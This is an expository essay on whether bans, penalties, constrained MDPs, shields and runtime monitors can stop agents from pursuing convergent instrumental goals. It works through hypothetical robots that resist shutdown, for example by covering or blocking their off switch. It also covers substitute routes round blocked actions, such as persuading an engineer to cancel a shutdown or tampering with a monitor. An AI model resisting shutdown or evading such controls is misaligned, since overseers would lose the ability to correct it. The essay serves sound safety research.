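# Can limits on an agent's state transitions block convergent instrumental goals?

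## Bostrom's convergent instrumental goals and the question about constraints

Instrumental convergence is the idea that capable agents with very different aims would tend to settle on many of the same means. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a company or a chess program. A final goal is something an agent pursues as an end in itself. A convergent instrumental goal is one that helps achieve many different final goals in many situations, as money helps people who want to buy different things. The usual examples are staying in existence, gathering resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. AI safety researchers worry about these goals because a machine with a harmless final goal could come to pursue them even though nobody built them in.

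One possible remedy is to restrict which situations the agent can move between. Such restrictions might make the worrying strategies impossible, or they might only make those strategies unattractive in the cases someone has examined. The two results can look the same from the outside.

### The thesis and its two claims

The standard statement of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which defends two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's level of intelligence places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, so a very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. We therefore cannot infer a machine's final goals from its intelligence.

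The instrumental convergence thesis restores some predictability. Bostrom holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, and that this is true for "a wide range of final goals" and in many different situations. He infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

Bostrom infers a claim about what agents will pursue from a claim about which means are useful. The claim about usefulness could be true even if no agent ever noticed it. For an agent to pursue a useful means, it must also recognise the means as useful, which Bostrom thinks is more likely the more intelligent the agent is, and it must lack a better one. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates this last condition with air travel. Buying a $20,000 ticket to San Francisco is more useful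 to a traveller who wants to get there than doing nothing, but a traveller who can buy a ticket for $400 will not do it.

Several recent papers question the step between the two claims. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) quotes only the usefulness claim as Bostrom's thesis and argues that substantial further assumptions are needed to conclude that machines will resist being shut down. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for expecting AI systems to seek power rests on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes a version strong enough. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he doubts how much it predicts, since without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always rank its options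 by how much power they confer. These arguments don't refute the usefulness claim, but they do mean that an agent that fails to pursue a convergent goal may have had no good reason to pursue it, with or without a constraint.

### Bostrom's reasons

Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has an instrumental reason to preserve itself, because if it is still around later, it can often act then to make success more likely. He allows that a designer could build an agent that places no final value on its own survival, but expects that even this agent would care about survival instrumentally, to some degree and under a fairly wide range of conditions.

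Bostrom uses "goal-content integrity" to mean keeping one's final goals unaltered. An agent is more likely to act for its present goals in the future if it still has them then, which gives it a reason to prevent changes to them. The argument applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will constantly revise its subgoals as it learns. Bostrom considers this motive in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself or move to another machine may have little need for any particular body, but would still need its successors to share its goals. He also lists exceptions, such as an agent that changes its final goals to win the trust of others.

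Bostrom argues that agents with many different goals have reason to acquire resources because, with advanced enough technology, space, time, matter and free energy can serve almost any purpose. More computing power lets an agent think faster or for longer, and more material lets it build backups and defences. Even a modest goal need not limit how many resources an agent uses. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could keep using extra resources to recheck its count, so long as no other action has a higher expected value. But Bostrom adds that acquiring resources may not be worth the effort if the agent lacks the technology to do it easily or if competitors have already taken what is within reach.

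His two remaining categories are cognitive enhancement, meaning better reasoning and more knowledge, and technological perfection, meaning more efficient ways of turning inputs into what the agent values. These also depend on the agent's circumstances. For example, an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

Bostrom ends the discussion with a caution important for anyone who hopes to forbid these strategies. He writes that we can predict that the agent would pursue the instrumental values, but not the particular actions it would take, and that a superintelligent agent might find ways that do not readily occur to people.

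### Omohundro's reservation

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made much of this argument a few years earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He described "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design, including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and preserve their utility function, which scores outcomes by desirability. His running example is a robot built to play chess. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued that a chess robot plays no more chess once somebody turns it off, so it will give a very low score to any action that allows a shutdown and will act strongly to prevent one.

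Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that nobody would say a typical person has a drive to file a tax return, although filing one may well be a convergent instrumental goal. Omohundro's definition is less psychological than the word suggests. He defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a later text from Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems, includes a similar qualification, stating that systems will act on these tendencies "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

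The reservation leaves room for a constraint but does not define what would count as counteracting. A designer could give the robot a competing goal, penalise the unwanted behaviour, or take away the means. Omohundro doubted that taking away the means would work. In his talk, he considers operating-system barriers that keep a system from its own machine code, and he expects that a sufficiently intelligent system with a reason to modify itself would treat them "as problems to solve". This prediction concerns barriers that can be bypassed, so it leaves open whether any barrier could be impossible to bypass.

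### States, transitions and rewards

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares call Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments intuitively compelling but primarily philosophical. Stating a constraint exactly requires a model of choice over time. Sutton and Barto introduce the usual model in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards). One of the chapter's examples is a battery-powered robot that collects empty drink cans in an office.

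A state is a complete description, within the model, of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. "Complete" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future, which is called the Markov property. The can-collecting robot has two states, battery high and battery low. Its actions in either state are to search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the battery is low it can also return to its base and recharge.

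A transition is a move from one state to another, and the transition function gives the probability of each possible next state for a given current state and action. After each step the robot receives a reward, which is a single number. It gets one point for every can, and minus three if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. The chapter leaves the remaining quantities as letters. The table uses invented figures for them: a search collects two cans on average, a wait collects one, and each uncertain outcome of a search has a probability of one half.

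| Battery now | Action | Battery next | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Search | High | 1/2 | 2 |
| High | Search | Low | 1/2 | 2 |
| High | Wait | High | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Search | Low | 1/2 | 2 |
| Low | Search | High, after a rescue | 1/2 | −3 |
| Low | Wait | Low | 1 | 1 |
| Low | Recharge | High | 1 | 0 |

A policy is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. To compare policies one adds up the rewards that each can expect, usually with later rewards counting for less. The discount rate, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less, and the total is

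R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a transition function, rewards and a discount rate, γ. Only the next reward counts when γ is 0, while a steady reward of 1 per step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, when γ is 0.9.

Even this small model contains an instrumental goal. Recharging earns the robot nothing. Consider, though, the policy of searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low, and write H and L for what the policy is worth from each state. With γ at 0.9,

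H = 2 + 0.9 × (½H + ½L) and L = 0 + 0.9 × H,

which gives H ≈ 13.8 and L ≈ 12.4. Waiting forever on a low battery is worth only 10, and no other policy does better than recharging. The robot gains nothing from going back to base except access to a state in which searching is safe, and that is enough. The conclusion depends on the figures, however. If γ falls below two-thirds, waiting becomes the better choice on a low battery, and the robot no longer has a reason to recharge.

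A permanent shutdown fits into the same scheme. The chapter represents the end of a task as an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and yields zero reward. An agent that could otherwise have kept collecting positive rewards loses them all when it enters that state, and Omohundro's chess robot would act to avoid this loss. Goals fit less easily because, by convention, the reward calculation lies outside the agent, which cannot change it at will. A model in which an agent can rewrite its own goal therefore has to include that goal in the state.

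### What it would take to rule a strategy out

The can-collecting robot suggests that, roughly, removing an action blocks it, while penalizing an outcome only discourages it. The chapter leaves recharging out of the action set for a high battery because it would always be foolish there, so no policy can recharge in that state, whatever the rewards. Running the battery flat is possible and carries only a three-point penalty. If a search brought in ten cans on average instead of two, the best policy would be to search on a low battery and risk needing a rescue.

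Bostrom's thesis is about what is likely across many goals and situations, so it allows exceptions. According to Arbital, a claim of instrumental convergence concerns a default or a majority of cases. It is not a forecast of what engineers will build, since they might deliberately construct an agent that avoids the strategy. Bostrom's thesis is therefore compatible with a robot that never resists being switched off in the one office where somebody tested it, and even with a thousand such robots if the office gave them no opportunity or no reason to resist.

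Ruling a strategy out is a much stronger claim. It has to hold for every policy, including those nobody would expect the agent to adopt, and for every environment in a specified class. But it does not depend on the agent's final goal, because a transition missing from the model is unavailable whether the agent counts sand or plays chess.

Specifying which transitions to remove is harder. Self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal-content integrity are purposes, but a rule on transitions has to be written in terms of moves from one state to another. Translating purposes into transitions is easy for the can-collecting robot, because its table has seven rows and anyone can read off every way of ending up with a charged battery. A real office has no such table, and Bostrom cautioned that the actions that serve a known purpose may be ones nobody thought of. The open question is which transitions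 a rule would have to remove, and in which environments, so that no policy could preserve the agent, enlarge its resources or protect its goals.

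## Making a strategy impossible, pointless or expensive

Suppose a designer wants a robot to leave its off switch alone. The designer could remove every way for the robot to reach the switch, arrange its goals so that tampering brings it no benefit, or deduct points for tampering. All three versions might leave the switch alone in a test, but they differ in how far that result carries over to untested robots and surroundings.

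### What the designer changes

Blocking a strategy works by changing which transitions are available. A rule blocks a strategy in an environment class (a stated set of environments) if no policy can carry it out in any of them, whatever the agent wants.

Removing the motive means changing how the agent values outcomes so that it gains nothing from the strategy, even though the strategy remains available and some policies use it. The claim that the agent gains nothing can also cover a whole class of environments, but only for agents that value outcomes as the designer intended. A mistake in building the agent, or a later change to its goals, could bring the motive back.

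Discouraging a strategy makes it worth less to the agent than the alternatives in particular environments, though the agent still wants what the strategy would bring. The usual method is a penalty, which reduces the agent's reward for an action but leaves the action available. The same penalty may be too small to discourage the strategy in an environment where it earns more reward.

For a given environment, let U be the highest expected value the agent can get by using the strategy, and L the highest it can get without using it. The agent has a reason to use the strategy when U is greater than L. To discourage the strategy, the designer subtracts a penalty c and has to show that U − c is less than L in each environment examined. To remove the motive, the designer changes the agent's valuation so that U is no greater than L anywhere in the class. (If U equals L, the agent is indifferent.)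 If the designer blocks the strategy, no policy can use it, so U is undefined.

### A robot that delivers parcels

A hypothetical warehouse robot delivers one parcel per step for N steps and earns one point per parcel. Halfway through, there is a 50% chance that someone switches it off permanently. The robot can prevent this by covering the switch at the start, which takes one step. There is no discounting, so a late parcel is worth as much as an early one.

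If the robot leaves the switch alone, it delivers all N parcels half the time and N/2 parcels the other half:

L = ½ × N + ½ × N/2 = 0.75N.

If it covers the switch, it loses one step and delivers a parcel in each of the others, so U = N − 1. Covering the switch therefore gains it

U − L = 0.25N − 1.

A penalty deters the robot only if it is larger than this gain.

| Steps (N) | Expected score, leaving the switch alone | Expected score, covering it | The same, with a penalty of 2 | Penalty needed |
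|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 9 | 7 | More than 1.5 |
| 12 | 9 | 11 | 9 | More than 2 |
| 40 | 30 | 39 | 37 | More than 9 |
| 100 | 75 | 99 | 97 | More than 24 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 999 | 997 | More than 249 |

A designer who tested the robot on ten-step jobs would find that a penalty of 2 deters it from covering the switch. On a 100-step job, covering the switch would still put the robot 22 points ahead after the penalty. The penalty needed grows without limit as N increases, so no fixed penalty works for every N. On very short jobs, the robot has no reason to cover the switch. When N is 2, covering it scores 1 and leaving it alone scores 1.5, so the robot would pass a test even without a penalty.

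The designer could make the penalty grow with the length of the job. A penalty of 0.25N is always enough here, but we can only work that out because we know the other figures. If the chance of a shutdown is p instead of one half, the gain becomes ½pN − 1, and if each parcel earns ten points, the gain is ten times as large. To set the penalty, the designer has to know all of these quantities, or at least an upper limit on the gain they produce.

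Deleting the action of covering the switch requires none of this knowledge. Without that action, the robot cannot cover the switch, whatever the length of the job, the chance of a shutdown or the value of a parcel. But it could still use a substitute strategy, such as stacking parcels in front of the switch. The designer could also remove the motive, for example by crediting the robot at shutdown with the parcels it would otherwise have delivered. Leaving the switch alone would then be worth N, and covering it only N − 1.

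### Constraints with a budget

Safe reinforcement learning, the study of how to train agents without letting them do damage, has its own versions of these remedies. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) describes the constrained Markov decision process as the most common framework in recent years. The designer adds one or more costs to an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), counts them separately from the reward, and sets a limit on each. The agent must find the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected total costs stay within the limits.

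A constrained agent can still do the forbidden thing, because the limit applies to an average over many runs. Suppose the constraint counts 1 each time the parcel robot covers the switch, and the average count per run must not exceed 0.1. On a 100-step job, the robot's best policy is to cover the switch with a probability of 0.1, which raises its expected score from 75 to 77.4. This policy satisfies the constraint, even though the robot disables its off switch in an average of one run out of ten.

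This is normal for such systems. Kushwaha and colleagues note that the best policy may have to choose actions at random, because a mixture can use up a budget exactly where a single action would overshoot it or fall short. In a small example from *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), the expected-cost budget is 0.5, and the best policy picks each of two actions half the time. It meets the budget on average, though some runs exceed it. They present this as an advantage, since a method that forbade the costly action outright would lose the reward that comes with it. That reasoning works for a delivery company with a fuel budget, but not for an agent that disables its off switch in one run out of ten, because that one run may be enough to cause the harm the switch was meant to prevent.

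If the budget is zero, however, any policy with a positive chance of covering the switch exceeds it, whatever the reward. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) shows that the zero-risk problem is equivalent to an ordinary decision process with the unsafe states and the actions leading to them deleted.

Many training methods turn the budget back into a penalty. They multiply the cost by a number called a Lagrange multiplier and subtract the result from the reward. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint. During training, the algorithm raises the multiplier when the agent exceeds its budget and lowers it when the agent is under budget.

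The parcel robot shows a weakness of penalties. On a 100-step job, covering the switch gains 24 points, so the robot always covers it if the penalty is below 24 and never does if the penalty is above 24. At exactly 24, it scores 75 however often it covers the switch, so no penalty makes covering it one time in ten the only best choice. Massiani and colleagues give a similar example, in which only one penalty makes the right policy optimal, and that penalty makes every other policy optimal too. They conclude that penalties alone are badly suited to tasks that allow some risk. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues add that methods based on multipliers give no formal guarantee of safety, either during training or for the resulting policy.

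### Shields

Some limits have to hold at every step. Exceeding a torque limit once may ruin a robot arm. Kushwaha and colleagues report that engineers often enforce such limits with a mechanism outside the learning agent. A shield is one such mechanism.

A shield sits between an agent and its environment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical kind, which receives the current state and the agent's chosen action at each step. If the action is allowed in that state, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield replaces it with one that is allowed. The shield's decisions do not depend on how the agent was trained or what it is trying to achieve, so it guarantees that, under any policy, a system that starts in a safe state never reaches a bad one.

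To ban an outcome completely, a designer also has to forbid the earlier actions that make it unavoidable. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is heading for a pedestrian and is already too close to stop. Every action available to it ends in a collision. A rule that forbids only the final move into the collision would leave the car with no permitted action, so the rule has to apply earlier, while the car can still brake. Massiani and colleagues use the term "viability kernel" for the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. A complete ban has to remove every transition that leads out of this set, and to find those transitions, the designer has to know how the system behaves several steps ahead.

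A shield therefore enforces safety within the assumed model, as Heck and colleagues put it. In the terms used above, a classical shield blocks the agent from reaching the bad states, and the environment class is the set of environments that the model describes correctly. If the warehouse has a second door that the model leaves out, the shield's guarantee does not apply.

A classical shield can also be too strict to be useful. It forbids any action that has any chance of leading to a bad state, and in an uncertain world that may be most actions. Researchers have therefore built probabilistic shields, which tolerate some risk. A common type judges each action separately and forbids it if the risk of disaster afterwards is more than a chosen multiple of the lowest risk the agent could achieve from the current state.

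Heck and colleagues show that these local shields do not guarantee that total risk stays within a limit. One of their examples has three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster, and the third step carries a 10% chance whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% if the agent takes neither gamble, 19% if it takes one and 27.1% if it takes both. Suppose the limit is 20% and the shield permits any action that no more than doubles the lowest achievable risk. At the first step, the gamble raises the risk from 10% to 19%, so the shield permits it. From the second step on, the gamble again raises the risk from 10% to 19%, so the shield permits that too. The agent can therefore follow the rule at every step and still exceed the limit, with a total risk of 27.1%.

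A better local rule would not fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1 there is an environment, with only five states, in which no shield can make every policy safe while leaving every safe policy unchanged. In their example, the agent enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state offers a harmless action and a disastrous one, and the probability of disaster must not exceed 50%. An agent that would choose the disastrous action in only one of the states is within the limit, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to end in disaster. When an agent in the first state tries to take the disastrous action, whether the shield should block it depends on what the agent would have done in the second state. The shield has no record of that, because the agent never went there. It must therefore either interfere with some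 agents that were within the limit or let through some that were not.

When the limit is zero, the conflict disappears, and the classical shield is both completely safe and as permissive as possible. For limits above zero, Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. Their pessimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have behaved as badly as possible on the paths it did not take. This keeps every policy within the limit, but in their experiments the shield permitted only the actions that a classical shield would. Their optimistic shield is based on the assumption that the agent would have behaved as well as possible on those paths, so it blocks few actions and gives only a weak guarantee. They also construct shields that learn from records of past behaviour and become more permissive while remaining safe, although these can need a great many records.

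All of these methods require a model of the environment. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this requirement with a shield that uses a learned estimate of future costs. The shield's guarantee limits only the expected cost, so it does not make any particular outcome impossible, and it is only as tight as the estimate is accurate. Their method may well be the more practical choice where nobody has a model.

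*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes something similar for software agents that act through tools such as purchasing systems. In SARC (state, action space, reward and constraints), a gate checks each action against a list of hard constraints before the action reaches a tool. In a simulated purchasing task run with 50 random seeds, agents behind the gate violated no hard constraints as long as the checks were exact. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the gate stopped whatever the checks identified. When Besanson introduced errors into the checks or let the gate fail at times, violations returned roughly in proportion to the errors. SARC also requires that no action can reach a tool without being checked, and a designer has to establish this separately for each system.

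### Whether a penalty can replace a ban

A designer might hope to avoid all this machinery by making the penalty enormous. Besanson gives a short counterexample. An agent can choose a safe action, which earns nothing, or a risky one. The risky action earns a reward G with probability 1 − ε and violates a hard constraint with probability ε, in which case the agent pays a penalty M. The risky action is worth

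(1 − ε)G − εM,

which is greater than zero whenever ε is less than G/(G + M).

If a risky action earns 10 points when there is no violation and loses 990 when there is, the agent takes it whenever the chance of a violation is below 1%. At a chance of 0.5%, the action is worth 9.95 − 4.95, or 5 points. Raising the penalty to 9,990 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but under any finite penalty the agent still takes the risk if the chance of a violation is small enough. A separate constraint that allows no chance of a violation rules out the risky action however large the reward is.

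Besanson fixes the penalty first and then picks a probability that defeats it. If we fix the probability first, a sufficient penalty always exists. At a probability of 0.5%, for example, any penalty above 1,990 makes the agent choose the safe action. Besanson describes the claim as narrow, saying that it shows only that failure cases exist, not that penalties are always inadequate. But the formal statement refers to settings in which no finite penalty can guarantee compliance, and the example supports this only if a setting includes probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. The parcel robot example has the same structure, with job length in place of probability. In both cases, some penalty works in each environment, but no single penalty works in all of them.

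A large enough penalty can therefore have the same effect as a ban if something, such as discounting, limits what the agent stands to gain. If the parcel robot discounts at γ = 0.9, all its future parcels together are worth at most 10 points, however long the job is. A penalty of more than 10 points, applied at the moment the robot covers the switch, then deters it for every N and every chance of a shutdown. The designer still has to know the discount rate and the value of a parcel.

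Thomas and colleagues work out a sufficient penalty for a more general case. They assume that the environment is deterministic, that every reward lies between a minimum r_min and a maximum r_max, and that an agent which can no longer avoid an unsafe state will enter one within H steps. Once it does, it stays there and pays C at every step. At best, an unsafe action brings the agent the maximum reward for H steps and then −C forever. At worst, a safe action brings it the minimum reward forever. The safe action is certain to be better if

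C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ at 0.9, a punishment C of 1.87 is enough when failure comes within 10 steps. When failure may take 100 steps, C has to be about 37,650, because discounting greatly reduces the effect of a distant punishment.

Massiani and colleagues prove that some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe if rewards are bounded, the agent discounts the future, the environment is deterministic and the time to failure has an upper limit. Those policies are also optimal under an outright ban, and any larger penalty has the same effect. Besanson's counterexample doesn't meet these conditions, because violations happen by chance and an agent could be lucky for any length of time. Massiani and colleagues add that the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute. A designer could choose a very large one instead, but they warn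 that this can make it hard for a learning agent to explore and for the algorithm to solve the problem numerically.

They also simulate a satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. When the satellite earned a reward only for reaching its target orbit, any penalty above zero was enough to keep it safe. When it earned a reward for being near the right height, whatever its speed, the penalty had to be 111. When its reward instead fell for moving fast and using its thruster, the penalty had to be at least 136. Only the reward differed between these cases, since the satellite, the ways it could fail and the discount rate stayed the same. A missing transition is unavailable whatever the agent's goal, but a penalty that is large enough for one goal may be far too small for another. This is a serious difficulty for using penalties against convergent instrumental goals, because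 Bostrom's thesis concerns agents with many different final goals.

Both theorems are about optimal policies. An agent that is half trained or makes mistakes can still take a penalised action, but not a banned one. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, most of which had to move forward without falling over. They set the penalty by their formula, using the rewards observed so far and a learned model of the robot's movements. Their robots earned at least as much reward as those trained by competing methods, with a fraction of the safety violations, but some violations remained. Massiani and colleagues note that their proof does not hold when a neural network represents the policy or the values, because the network's estimates for safe and unsafe states then affect one another. They write that it is an open question whether any finite penalty is enough in that case.

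## Why forbidding one route can leave another open

A ban removes only the moves its designer described. An agent with a reason to make those moves can look for others that have the same effect. The parcel robot, for example, could stack parcels in front of its off switch. If agents can usually find such substitutes, constraints will change how they pursue instrumental goals but won't stop them from doing so.

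### The argument from search

The argument has four premises.

1. The agent searches its options for good means to its goal and picks the best one it finds.
2. The forbidden means scored well in that search. Otherwise, nobody would have needed to forbid it.
3. Similar means score nearly as well, because the agent valued the forbidden one for its results, and other means have much the same results.
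4. The rule does not cover these similar means.

The conclusion is that the agent will switch to one of the substitutes. The third premise is stronger than necessary, since a substitute only has to beat the best harmless option. On a 100-step job, the parcel robot scores 99 if it covers the switch and 75 if it leaves the switch alone. If stacking parcels took ten steps, the robot would still score 90 that way, which is more than 75.

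The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calls such a substitute the "nearest unblocked strategy". Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates the problem with a story about an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first, it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. With more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers add a penalty for that, and the AI switches to cocaine. As they add more penalties, it considers inventing a new drug, building a separate machine to administer heroin, paying people to do it, and running an advertising campaign. After the last patch, it goes back to taking out the garbage, and the problem seems solved until the AI becomes able to alter brains directly. The programmers use penalties, but bans on the same actions would have left the same alternatives open.

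Yudkowsky expects this pattern when three conditions hold. First, the AI chooses actions for their consequences, or searches in some other way that can find a similar option when one is blocked. Second, the domain is too rich for the designer to be sure of having described every relevant alternative. Tic-tac-toe does not meet this condition, because if an agent may not play in the centre, anyone can check the other squares and confirm that none works almost like it. Third, the designer cannot say exactly what counts as success. Chess does not meet this condition, because a programmer who cannot list the good moves can still define checkmate.

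The chess example suggests describing the forbidden result instead of the forbidden actions. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, defines an off switch as working in a state if and only if a human order to shut down in that state would lead to shutdown. Nayebi uses this definition in a reward, but it would also work in a ban. A ban on entering any state where the switch does not work would cover blankets, stacked parcels and cut wires, so the fourth premise would be false for all of them. The designer would need a model accurate enough to identify those states. The ban also would not stop an agent from talking people out of pressing the switch, because the switch would still work.

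Yudkowsky cites people who respond to a new law by barely complying with it as evidence that real agents behave this way. Eurisko, an early AI program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, is a closer case. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each side to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko suggested using warships as tenders so they could swap places with damaged ships at the front. The organisers changed the rules to make swapping slower. Lenat reported that the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that favoured a ship that sank itself when damaged to keep the fleet agile. This shows that patching can fail in a complicated game, but the organisers had never tried to prove that they had covered every route.

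The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on the Arbital entry, agrees with most of it but doubts the problem will matter much. He thinks that a system built to maximise something, with ad hoc penalties to exclude bad solutions, is so clearly unworkable that reasonable people will build something else. Yudkowsky replies that the alternatives would probably also turn out to maximise something over a rich set of options, once somebody worked them out in detail. They disagree about how widely the first premise applies.

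### Learning from a series of patches

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has suggested that an AI might learn what a series of patches has in common. He imagines a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its programmer forbids it to break white vases, but it then breaks a blue one and, after another patch, a red one. A person would realise that the programmer wants no vases broken, and a robot might infer this too. With enough varied examples, it might even infer restrictions that nobody wrote down. Armstrong leaves open whether this would work, and whether the AI might instead learn to manipulate the people writing the patches.

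In his entry, Yudkowsky says that a set of examples chosen by people is unlikely to capture every strategy they object to. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of poisonous molecules has an extremely complicated boundary, and he thinks the same is true of bad strategies. What a system learns from the examples also depends largely on which generalisation is simplest. "Break no vases" is simpler than a list of colours, so a system that favours simple rules would probably learn it. But if a person rewards the robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than whatever the person had in mind.

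Even if the learning goes well, a learned boundary supports a weaker claim than a ban does. It will usually have some errors, and an agent that searches for high-scoring options may find them.

### What a move does and why the agent makes it

A rule on transitions, however well it describes the forbidden moves, can refer only to what a move does, whereas a goal is instrumental because of why the agent pursues it. When the can-collecting robot charges its battery, the transition is the same whether the robot does so to keep collecting cans or to keep existing.

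Suppose a designer worried about self-preservation deletes the robot's recharging action. Starting from a high battery, the best policy is then to search until the battery is low and wait forever. The value of the best policy falls from about 13.8 to about 11.8. Waiting uses no charge in this model, so the robot never runs out of charge. The ban therefore means the robot collects fewer cans, but it is no less likely to survive.

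Privacy law has a similar problem. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing consider an American health privacy law that lets hospital employees use medical information for treatment but not for gossip. An employee could open the same record for either purpose, so Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue that automatic enforcement requires a formal account of what it means to act for a purpose. They say a person acts for a purpose when the action is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible. An auditor can use a Markov decision process to work out the best plans for treating patients, then compare them with what the employee did.

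This comparison helps only where different purposes call for different actions. If the can-collecting robot recharges in the middle of a job, its behaviour fits both a plan to collect cans and a plan to survive. If it recharges after its last job ever, only the plan to survive fits. Convergent instrumental goals are especially hard to audit this way because they probably also serve the designer's intended final goal. A designer who wants a rule on transitions therefore has to forbid an unwanted effect, such as a disabled switch, instead of the unwanted purpose.

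### What a monitor can enforce

Computer security offers an exact account of which rules a monitor can enforce. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considers mechanisms that watch a program's steps and stop the program when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor cannot see the future, and it does not know what the program would have done in other circumstances. Schneider shows that it can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

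- We can tell whether a run breaks the rule by looking at that run alone.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of steps.

Rules that meet all three of Schneider's conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The table applies these conditions to rules a designer might want to impose on an agent.

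| Rule | Safety property? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Never disable the off switch | Yes | The violation shows at the step that disables the switch |
| Never hold more than 100 units of a resource | Yes | The violation shows at the step that exceeds the limit |
| Eventually return every borrowed resource | No | After any finite time, the agent could still return it later |
| Never pass hints about its goals to a successor | No | Whether a message contains a hint depends on what the agent would have written if its goals were different |
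| Never recharge for the sake of survival | No | An agent that recharges for the sake of its task can produce an identical run |

The rule about hints resembles Schneider's example of information flow. Whether information passes from one variable to another depends on how their values are related across many possible runs, so it can't be determined from a single run. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as a ban on all messages to the successor. But Schneider warns that a stricter rule may also forbid harmless runs, or in the extreme case, all runs.

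Adding a deadline can turn the rule about borrowed resources into a safety property, but a monitor still cannot make the agent return anything. Schneider similarly notes that a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver the goods, but cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing. Shutdown is easier to enforce because a monitor that can halt the agent can carry out the shutdown order itself.

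Schneider sees no material difference between replacing a forbidden step, as a shield does, and halting the program. Later researchers proved that monitors that can insert and suppress actions can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. But these monitors still check one run at a time, so they cannot distinguish two purposes that produce the same run.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The rule is a safety property because any violation would show in a finite time, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing to prevent one. It could enforce a limit measured in program steps, because it can halt the program.

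A monitor also needs a correct and complete account of what the program does. One of Schneider's examples is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. He points out that there may be many ways to send a message, some buried deep in the system, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. If it leaves one out, the fourth premise of the argument from search is true of that route. The program must also be unable to alter the monitor. This matters more for an agent that pursues goals than for ordinary software, because an agent with a reason to break the rule also has a reason to tamper with whatever enforces it.

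### Lists of permitted moves

A designer may be able to list enough good strategies for an AI even without being able to list every bad one. Yudkowsky draws this conclusion from the nearest unblocked strategy problem. He wants AIs to work within a set of approved strategies, rather than be free to use any strategy that isn't on a blacklist.

A list of permitted moves blocks routes that nobody foresaw, whereas a list of forbidden moves leaves them open. Omitting a move from the permitted list may make the agent less useful, but it does not give the agent a new way around the rule. A permitted list is the best answer to the argument from search, because the designer no longer has to predict what the agent will substitute for a blocked route.

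Whether a list of permitted moves blocks unforeseen routes depends on how precisely it describes each move. If the list permits the agent to send emails, the agent can send an invoice, but it can also send a message that persuades an engineer to cancel a shutdown. The broader the permitted category, the more unforeseen routes it may contain.

Narrow categories make the agent less useful. The inventiveness that Bostrom warned about could also lead an agent to a treatment or design nobody had thought of, and a strict list of what is permitted excludes those along with the harmful routes. This would matter little for a system that schedules trains, but a research system could lose much of its value.

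*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter that works in much the same way. A "judge" function examines each output of a model, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with one it is known to accept. Everything that leaves the filter therefore satisfies the judge, provided the model always finishes its computation. The filter slows the system, and the replacements can make it less accurate. Melo and colleagues say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

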